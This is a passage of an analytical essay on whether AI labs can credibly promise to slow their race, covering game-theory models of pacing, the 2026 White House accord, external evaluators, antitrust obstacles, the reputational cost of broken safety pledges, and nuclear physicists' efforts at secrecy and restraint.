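*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*) ≤ *r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*

The discount rate cancels, which leaves

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by pacing. If *g* is 0.25 and *α* − *β* is 0.2, the cutoff is 0.15, or about a 14 per cent chance of disaster in a year. If safety research moved twice as fast, the cutoff would fall to 0.10, because the firms would give up less growth by pacing.

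Evan Hubinger's minimum estimate of about 1 per cent a year is far below either figure, so firms that believed it and cared only about profit would again prefer to race.

### Why a shared preference may not be enough

Two firms can both prefer pacing and still race, because neither controls the other's choice. Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing strategy, in which a firm always moves at full speed, with a pacing strategy, in which its speed depends on where the firms stand. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader either waits or keeps racing, whichever is more profitable. Once the firms are level, they race up to the safety threshold and then keep pace with it. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up.

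Let *α* be 0.3 and *β* be 0.1, so that *α* − *β* is still 0.2. The table shows which strategies can form an equilibrium when firms respond only to the current capabilities and threshold.

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | Racing; permanent pacing is impossible |
| 0.15 to 0.225 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 0.225 | Pacing; permanent racing is impossible |

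At the lower cutoff, joint pacing becomes as good as joint racing. Below it, joint pacing is worth less, and a firm that races forever gets at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does, so it won't accept joint pacing.

The upper cutoff is the hazard above which a leader on the threshold would slow down even if its rival, a little behind, always raced. By briefly slowing to speed *g*, the leader gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α* and avoids a hazard of *λ*. The rate *β* doesn't affect this choice because the rival advances just as fast either way. The leader therefore slows down when *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 0.225 with these figures.

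Between the cutoffs, the firms again face the assurance game. Both would do better if both paced, but a firm that expects its rival to race should race too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which uses different figures, a leader that slows down until a racing rival catches up loses about 1.5 per cent of its value. A conditional promise could help most here. If each firm promises to pace as long as the other does, and to race for ever if the other races, neither gains by speeding up.

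Firms still have to make the promise early enough. If the hazard is 0.2 and the discount rate 0.3, firms that have raced past the threshold for a little over three months would need to pause for almost ten months to let safety catch up. If they have raced for longer than that, they do better to keep racing, because during a pause the danger continues and their profits don't grow.

### What a rival can hide

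These results assume that each firm sees the other's progress immediately, but labs build and use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and deploying it. During the delay, a firm can race unseen and gain a lead before its rival reacts.

Below the lower cutoff, firms can't sustain pacing however short the delay is, and above the upper one they can sustain it however long the delay is. In between, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. With the figures above, the longest delay that works is about seven months at a hazard of 0.16 and about four years at a hazard of 0.2. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by reporting on models before their release.

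### The threat to start again

A promise to stop if a rival stops usually comes with a threat to start again if the rival cheats. A rival that doubts the threat will see less risk in cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines this problem for two countries that agree to pause for 36 months when one is six months behind the other.

In Gan's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly resumes and the other doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. With a 32 per cent chance of detection in time, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as complying, so any higher chance deters cheating. A country that catches its rival cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so its threat to restart is credible.

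Those payoffs assume that a race has a 40 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan bases the rest of the model on a scenario in which that chance is 80 per cent for a race that begins at the start of the pause. A country that restarted would regain an even share of control over the outcome. Gan values that share at 2 units, but a 20 per cent chance of survival reduces its value to 0.4. Restarting would also add 0.6 in development costs, so the country does better by waiting, even though its rival is cheating. The rival can work this out in advance, so no amount of monitoring will deter it.

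Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race easier to survive, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. But computing power keeps growing, so the time the follower would need to catch up through a secret project falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months a year after that. With less warning, the countries need more intensive monitoring, and after month 10.4 the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefits of cooperating. In this scenario, they can sustain the agreement only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, and they would need some other way to get through the first six months.

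A lower risk of catastrophe doesn't necessarily help sustain an agreement. If a full-speed race has a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the first day, but an agreement is worth so little that the countries would pay for monitoring only until month 0.1. In the main example, they would pay until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much.

A more evenly matched rival can catch up sooner. If the follower in Gan's main example had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months and would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring. American labs that are a few months apart are probably closer to this case than to the original pair.

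All these dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and there is no evidence of how much countries value survival or control. More generally, a founder who says the race will probably kill everyone will struggle to convince a rival with a threat to rejoin it. That founder would do better to support a penalty that doesn't require more racing, such as cutting off a cheat's supply of chips.

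### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signing showed that a government could get the main American rivals to make the same promise on the same day, so that nobody had to go first. The promise was modest. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also lists internal controls and stresses that the accord is voluntary.

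President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". It has no penalties, so a company that ignored it would risk mainly its reputation and its standing with the president, though the text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

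The accord also contains nothing about how fast companies may develop AI. A signatory could carry out every audit, satisfy its board and still train its next model as quickly as its chips allow. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the accord may speed up safety work and make hidden progress easier to see, both of which favour pacing, but it doesn't commit anyone to it.

A promise about speed would need a measure that every lab accepts. In November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed one based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each lab would adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross the next one until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. This is close to the pacing strategy, with the milestones as the safety threshold.

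In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures, which labs rarely share. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but thought a complete system would have to make up for several drawbacks of using loss as a limit. For example, loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later, so a lab could stay within a loss limit while its finished models became much more capable.

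### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) reported that the company had started giving embedded evaluators from METR employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Amodei had compared the arrangement with banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

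METR published two results on 5 November. The first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. This public disagreement shows that METR has some independence from Anthropic.

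The second result shows that rivals still can't see some important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on the removed material.

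A rival deciding whether to slow down would therefore have to trust METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence. That may be enough for a simple question, such as whether a lab has started a training run above an agreed size. It is less adequate for judging how much AI is speeding up a lab's research, where METR itself found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Safety is also a reason to remove details that would help competitors go faster, though this secrecy makes it harder for them to trust one another.

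### Why the labs can't simply agree

Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main obstacle is antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts are especially hostile to agreements that restrict output. If the leading labs agreed to delay their next models, they would limit the supply of a product that customers want. Companies that break this law can be fined $100 million or more, and their executives can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers can sue for three times their losses.

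Concern for safety may not be much of a defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is harmful. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. Courts give competitors more freedom to set genuine safety standards, so an agreement about testing would probably carry less legal risk than one about speed.

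Conditional promises are useful because each lab's promise depends on the others', but that dependence also creates the most legal risk. A lab can legally slow down on its own, and a rival that notices can legally decide to do the same, because neither has agreed to anything. If the labs make their promises depend on one another, a court could find that they have an agreement, and an assurance contract would leave little doubt that they do. Pachocki's suggestion that labs adopt common limits individually would carry less legal risk, although a lab that publicly invited its rivals to match its limits might still attract an investigation.

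One reason for this suspicion is that the labs that would agree to slow down would also benefit if nobody overtook them. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

Congress could avoid the problem by setting the limits itself. Companies that obey a legal speed limit aren't conspiring, and antitrust law generally lets them lobby for one together. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a law would also cover labs that never promised to stop. But *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

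## What a founder loses by breaking their word

Courts will rarely enforce a founder's safety promises, so a founder who keeps one against their own interest does so largely to avoid losing people's trust. Economists analyse this with repeated games, in which the same parties deal with one another many times and can treat someone worse after they break a promise.

### When reputation is enough

Suppose that breaking a promise brings a founder a one-time gain of *G*, and that the loss of trust then costs them *L* in every later year. The founder counts a loss next year as *δ* times as bad as the same loss now, a loss the year after as *δ*² times as bad, and so on, where *δ* is a number between 0 and 1. The later losses add up to *δL* + *δ*²*L* + *δ*³*L* + …, which equals *δL*/(1 − *δ*). A founder who weighs nothing else keeps the promise when

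*G* ≤ *δL*/(1 − *δ*)

If *L* is 1 and *δ* is 0.9, concern for reputation can keep the founder from breaking the promise for a gain of up to 9. If *δ* falls to 0.5, the limit is 1.

*δ* depends on the founder's patience and on the chance that trust will still matter next year. Take a founder who discounts the future by 5 per cent a year. If they also see a 5 per cent chance each year that the race will be decided for good, *δ* is about 0.9. If they put that chance at 47 per cent, which means expecting the race to last about two more years, *δ* is about 0.5. Reputation then protects a promise only against a gain of 1 from breaking it, down from 9, even though the founder is just as patient and honest as before.

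A known end date weakens the promise further. In the final year, a self-interested founder has no future trust to lose and so breaks the promise. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody will trust the founder in the final year, whatever happens the year before. The founder therefore has nothing to lose by breaking the promise a year early, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. In 1982 the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that if others see even a small chance that a player will keep their word regardless, a selfish player may imitate that kind of player until near the end. The imitation still stops at the point when the founder's promise matters most.

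*G* probably also rises as the race nears its end, since breaking a promise then could decide who wins. So a founder who says that superintelligence is two years away makes their warning more urgent but their promises harder to believe. However, a founder who expects to live in the world after the race may care a great deal about how governments and historians judge their conduct, and a winner might need an unprecedented degree of trust, unless they were powerful enough to ignore everyone else.

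Forgiveness weakens reputation too. If people withdraw their trust for only three years, the limit at *δ* = 0.9 falls from 9 to about 2.4.

### What each audience can withhold

*L* is the sum of what many different people might do, and a good number of them would rather the founder broke the promise.

If a founder breaks their word, staff can quit and recruits can turn down offers. This matters when a lab is small and its best researchers joined for its principles. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees joined for that reason. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and those who own shares would lose money if it left the race.

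Customers can leave a lab that breaks a promise to pause, but they mostly want the best model, and a lab that keeps the promise can't sell them one. A broken promise about training is also weak evidence that the company will break its contracts with customers, which they can enforce.

Investors can withhold money from a founder who breaks a promise to stop, but they may be relieved instead, because keeping the promise would mean giving up their returns. Investors gave Elon Musk's xAI billions of dollars even though Musk had signed the 2023 appeal for a pause. They do have some interest in a founder's reputation. Nolan found Dario Amodei's reputation among the risk factors in Anthropic's share prospectus, but a founder's reputation can help sell shares without including a willingness to stop.

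If a company breaks its word, regulators can stop giving it the benefit of the doubt and replace its voluntary policy with a law. But officials who fear falling behind China are unlikely to do so just because a lab declined to slow down.

Rivals can respond to a broken promise by refusing to hold back themselves. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic made future agreements harder, both between labs and with governments, in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. This may be the most serious loss for a founder who hopes to stop the race by agreement, though it doesn't affect one who never expected an agreement.

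The safety community (the researchers and campaigners who work on AI risk) can withhold endorsements, recruits and advice. It follows a founder's promises more closely than anyone else, but it has few good alternatives to support, and some members approved of the broken promise. The researcher David Dalrymple argued that voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024, when they might have led to a multilateral agreement, but that in 2026 racing was the right move even for most people now alive.

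Only people who mind a breach add to *L*, while those who welcome it add to *G*. If a third of the trust a founder depends on comes from people who mind, *L* falls from 1 to 1/3 and the limit at *δ* = 0.9 falls from 9 to 3. Earlier breaches also reduce the trust a founder has left to lose. Ruben Bloom, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalls Anthropic employees saying in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier, and later pointing to its scaling policy when it did push the frontier. Bloom had little trust left in the company by the time it revised that policy.

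Punishing companies for breaking promises can also discourage them from making promises. A reader of Mowshowitz's post complained that critics were harder on Anthropic for breaking its promises than on OpenAI, which in the reader's view laughed at the idea of safety. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, treated the anger as a further reason not to make hard commitments. If breaking a promise loses more trust than never making one, a cautious company will promise less, and outsiders will have less to hold it to.

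### Evidence from presidents

Fearon argues that leaders find it hard to back down from a public threat because voters would punish them for doing so. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost and have studied it for three decades.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence that leaders lose public approval when they make empty threats. In survey experiments, Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out, and in the other the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both, so any difference in approval came from the empty threat. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president had made one. The penalty was larger if the president had escalated further before backing down, and it was especially large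 among politically active citizens.

A penalty of that size may still be too small to change what a leader does. Trager objects in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz showed audience costs exist but didn't compare them with the political cost of going to war. In the notation above, Tomz estimated something like *L* but not *G*. A president who would lose 16 points by backing down but 25 by fighting an unpopular war will back down.

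Historical evidence is less favourable to the theory. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders avoided threats that would clearly commit them, and citizens cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched the leader's words. They found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. The few audience costs they found arose where the public was already hawkish.

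Evidence of this kind is hard to interpret. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* explains that the higher the audience costs a leader expects, the less likely the leader is to make an empty threat. History might therefore contain few punished bluffs because fear of punishment deters leaders from bluffing. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders avoid reckless bluffs because bluffing is bad policy, whatever voters think of inconsistency. The deliberately vague threats they document support this, but fear of voters could also explain why the threats were vague.

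It is unclear how much of this applies to founders, since scholars are unsure that it applies even to presidents outside military crises. *Trade Rage*, an article on economic threats, calls it unclear whether audience costs should appear beyond the security cases on which most tests have relied. Customers also can't remove a founder the way voters can remove a president, and Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote its founders. Finally, answering a survey requires no sacrifice, so someone who tells a pollster that they disapprove of a broken safety promise may go on paying for the chatbot.

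Snyder and Borghard's account of how leaders escape punishment for empty threats does seem to carry over. A leader can say that what happened was not the kind of thing the threat covered, or promise to respond later in some other way. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes a similar dispute. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project says this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI answered that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule only for models that could also work independently for long periods. When people have to study a policy's wording to decide whether a company broke it, usually few of them will get angry.

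### Scoring the companies' promises

If reputation worked well as a constraint, companies would mostly keep their public promises. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76 per cent, and the full team settled the rest.

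The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The largest gap was in protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17 per cent, though the results section gives 22.9 per cent. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

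These scores measure what companies disclosed as much as what they did. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it scored zero, even though there is some reason to keep such measures secret. Scores could also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a step towards a commitment even if the company also did something that undermined it. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound because they made neither. The commitments also included no promise to stop, so a high score is weak evidence of whether a company would give up anything large.

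The Seoul promises of 2024 came closer to that. Besides agreeing to publish safety frameworks, companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. The Midas Project (2025) found shortly after the deadline that most of the original 16 signatories had not done everything they promised. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported in November 2025 that 8 of the 20 companies that had signed by then had still not published a framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of the published frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them.

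Nobody appears to have repeated the White House study in 2026. The closest thing to a successor is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, in which seven outside experts graded companies' safety practices in general.

| | White House commitments | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence up to | 31 December 2024 | 3 June 2026 |
| Companies | 16 | 9 |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 37 indicators, graded by seven experts |
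| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Mistral, F |
| Weakest area | Security of model weights | Plans for existential safety, with no grade above D+ |

The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and the institute urged Anthropic to restore its pledge. But Anthropic kept its overall grade of C+ from the previous edition and still ranked first, while OpenAI slipped from C+ to C. A company can evidently drop its best-known promise and keep its ranking, at least when its competitors are doing much the same. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. The unchanged grade is more striking because one would expect them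 to object.

### After February 2026

Anthropic's change of policy should be a good test of what a company loses by breaking a promise, because many people had relied on the promise and its withdrawal was front-page news. In the nine months that followed, very little happened that looks like a penalty.

| | What happened afterwards | Why it shows little |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Headcount passed 5,000 | Nobody outside knows how many people turned down offers |
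| Departures | Jacob Coxon resigned in September | Coxon had joined after the change |
| Sales | Positive cash flow in the first half of the year, slower growth in the third quarter | New models and prices affect sales far more |
| Funding | The largest share offering on record | Investors may have liked the change, or ignored it |
| Regulation | A voluntary accord in September | Hacking incidents had intervened |

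The row on departures is the most instructive. Coxon's resignation was the best known of the year. It came after four months at the company, so Coxon must have joined in about May. Whatever Coxon thought of the dropped promise, it didn't stop them from joining. Mrinank Sharma, the other safety researcher whose resignation drew wide attention, left about two weeks before the promise was dropped.

Other events in the same months also affected Anthropic's reputation. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. The refusal earned it credit even from critics; Mowshowitz praised it in the same post where he condemned the broken promise. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of release. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) describes the first half of the year as a continuing conflict between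 the company's warnings and its position. No one could separate the effect of a policy document from the effects of these events, and there is no clean comparison with Anthropic's main rivals because they weakened their pledges too.

The safety community did withdraw support, and did so publicly. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". More than 1,000 people signed, including Nobel laureates. "Quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced itself. The number of signatures is a poor measure of trust lost over the pledge, because the statement also covers lobbying and self-improving AI. Its signatories include a co-founder of xAI and Guillaume Verdon, who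 is known for wanting AI to develop faster. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision of putting safety at the centre.

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By 28 November its market value had fallen back towards $1 trillion, but the policy change is unlikely to be the cause, because investors had known about it for nine months. No measurable loss in hiring, sales, funding or regulation can be traced to the broken promise, but there may be losses that statistics don't capture. For example, a rival that would have trusted Anthropic's word in a future negotiation might no longer do so.

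### Coming back, and being wrong

A founder who leaves makes a different promise, to stay out. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, by Jack Levy and colleagues (2015), comes closest to testing what happens when someone breaks such a promise. In its experiment, which builds on Tomz's design, Americans judged a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then went in. If people value consistency for its own sake, they should punish this as much as an empty threat. Respondents disapproved, but less than they did of a president who threatened force and backed down. A returning founder might hope for similar leniency, especially with a good explanation, such as a reckless new competitor.

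Investors would probably be eager to fund a founder who broke their word. Ilya Sutskever's new company raised $1 billion within four months of his leaving OpenAI in 2024, though he had made no promise to stay out of the industry. A famous founder who has been away could expect offers at least as large, so *G* would be very high. *L* might be high too, because a founder who has left to warn the world has little influence apart from people's trust, and would lose nearly all of it by returning. A founder who runs a lab has products, money and staff whether or not people trust them.

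A founder who leaves also risks losing credibility if the warning looks like a false alarm. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of it. Sceptics still bring up the episode when a lab calls a model dangerous.

Warnings about catastrophe are particularly likely to look wrong. If a founder leaves because of a 10 per cent chance of disaster within a decade, and is right about the odds, there is a 90 per cent chance that no disaster will happen and people will remember the founder as an alarmist. Fair-minded observers would adjust their opinions slowly. Suppose they think it equally likely that the yearly risk is 10 per cent, as a departing founder says, or 1 per cent, as critics say. After one year without a disaster, they should still give the founder's figure a 48 per cent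 chance of being right, and after five years 38 per cent. Newspapers will judge the founder sooner than that. If the departure prevented the disaster by helping to slow the race, the warning would still look like a false alarm, and if the disaster happened, there might be nobody left to acknowledge that the founder was right.

A founder who stays faces much less of this risk. If AI turns out well, they can say they helped build it, and if it turns out badly, they can say every other lab was building it too. Even a sincere founder who cares about their reputation therefore has a reason to keep warning in general terms and not leave.

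## Nuclear physicists who warned about the weapons they built

Several of the scientists who made nuclear weapons possible tried to keep the knowledge secret, opposed the next weapon or left the work. Their letters, reports and memoirs help to show what each of them gave up, whether others believed their motives, whether the programme changed, and whether they went back. None of them owned a weapons programme as a founder may own a company, but they too were in a race against a rival they feared.

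### Szilard's plan for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Each nucleus that broke up would release particles that broke up others, perhaps producing enough energy for a bomb. Szilard patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought the reaction wouldn't work and suspected Szilard of wanting to make money from the patent.

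In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might work. Szilard wanted any evidence of this kept secret, but Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility. When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

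By mid-March, teams at Columbia and in Paris had detected the neutrons. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published. Nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per split, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible, so on 31 March Szilard's group cabled Paris to propose a delay. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would wait to print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime.

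The plan protected scientists from losing credit for their discoveries, and it quickly won support. Two prominent British physicists backed it, a team in Washington promised to withhold its results, and Szilard's group brought in the editor of the main American physics journal. Joliot-Curie's team replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, and soon afterwards Joliot-Curie cabled, "my opinion is to publish now". On 22 April the team published its estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

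Joliot-Curie believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and feared losing funds for nuclear power if others published first. He also had reason to doubt that everyone else would keep quiet. Szilard was a refugee without a job, and Fermi had written to Paris two days after Szilard's first letter without mentioning secrecy. An American news service then wrongly reported that the Washington team had already announced the French discovery, when the team had seen a different and harmless kind of neutron. The French were in something like the assurance game, and they expected others to publish partly because of this mistake.

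American physicists did censor themselves a year later. In June 1940, as France was falling, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The government took no part. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

Columbia had already withheld the finding by Fermi's group that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Withholding it may have mattered a great deal, because German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they could never get enough of. Both the 1939 plan and the 1940 committee were ways to keep hostile countries behind, but neither required friendly laboratories to stop their research.

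### How fear of Germany made Szilard a builder

Once the French had published, Szilard thought Germany might build a bomb and saw an American bomb as the best protection. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter Szilard had drafted, urging President Roosevelt to act. A government committee promised $6,000 and then did very little for months. Szilard had argued against publication for a year, but he now used it as a threat. In February 1940 he wrote a paper on how to make a reactor work and asked the journal to delay printing it. Einstein then let the White House know that the paper would appear unless someone held it up.

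Szilard's view of the danger had not changed, since secrecy and speed were both ways to keep Hitler from getting the bomb first. His argument was much like the one for staying in the AI race, and it depended on Germany actually trying to build a bomb. From 1942 to 1946 Szilard was chief physicist at the Chicago laboratory that built the first reactor.

By the spring of 1945 Germany was close to defeat, and Szilard turned to preventing the bomb's use. He took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who refused to show it to President Truman. In July he circulated a petition arguing that America could not justify using the bomb on Japan, at least until it had published its peace terms and given Japan a chance to surrender. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) reports that between 65 and 150 people signed its various drafts. The physicist Edward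 Teller took the petition to Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, but never circulated it there. Teller recalled that the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, talked him out of it, saying that scientists had no business applying political pressure.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, insisted that the petition go through official channels and did not send it to the Secretary of War until August. An assistant filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. Groves, who had long disliked Szilard, then looked for evidence of wrongdoing to use against him and found none. Few of the signers worked on weapons after the war. Some had moral objections and others could not get security clearance, so it is hard to tell from their careers how much signing harmed them. Szilard moved into biology and did not return to weapons work.

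### Rotblat's silent departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos in 1944, also because he feared a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he wrote forty years later, he recalls Groves saying over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Late in 1944, Rotblat realized that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to leave.

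The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat disproved the details, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

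Rotblat's departure could not work as a signal because his colleagues heard only the cover story, so they could not judge his motive or be persuaded by it. The project continued as before. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

Rotblat's biographer, Brown (2025), writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that the circumstances were "far more complicated" than Rotblat's "moralistic account", but "no less noble". *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that some of his papers are inconsistent with parts of that account. Rotblat stayed in nuclear physics for several years. James Chadwick, who led the British team, wanted him back in Liverpool, partly to collate data that British scientists were bringing home from the bomb project.

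Rotblat resolved to change fields after the bombing of Hiroshima, and in 1950 he moved to a London medical college. Chadwick had warned him that the move would prevent his election to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, which did not elect him until he was 86. This later sacrifice was probably larger than the one he made at Los Alamos, and is better documented. From 1957 he was a leading figure in the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

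Many others at Los Alamos had joined because of Germany, and Rotblat asked why they stayed when that reason no longer applied. Most often, they answered that they were curious whether their calculations were right and would debate the bomb's use after the test. Others hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan and save American lives, so they put off their objections until after the war. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples and left decisions about the bomb to others.

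These are one man's impressions, from conversations he had before he announced his departure and long afterwards. They suggest how people can stay on a project after their reason for joining has gone. The scientists who stayed out of curiosity and those who stayed because of the war with Japan both put off their objections until the bomb existed, when it was too late to prevent it. Rotblat doesn't mention anyone promising in advance to stop if Germany dropped out, so by his account staying broke no promise. He also wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would not behave in the same way again.

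### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Teller and others wanted America to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion. According to a memorandum in the US Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, such a bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build one.

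The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but none of the eight members present endorsed such an effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the bomb "should never be produced" and wanted America to renounce it whatever the Soviets did. They hoped to set an example, and argued that America could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its large stock of atomic bombs.

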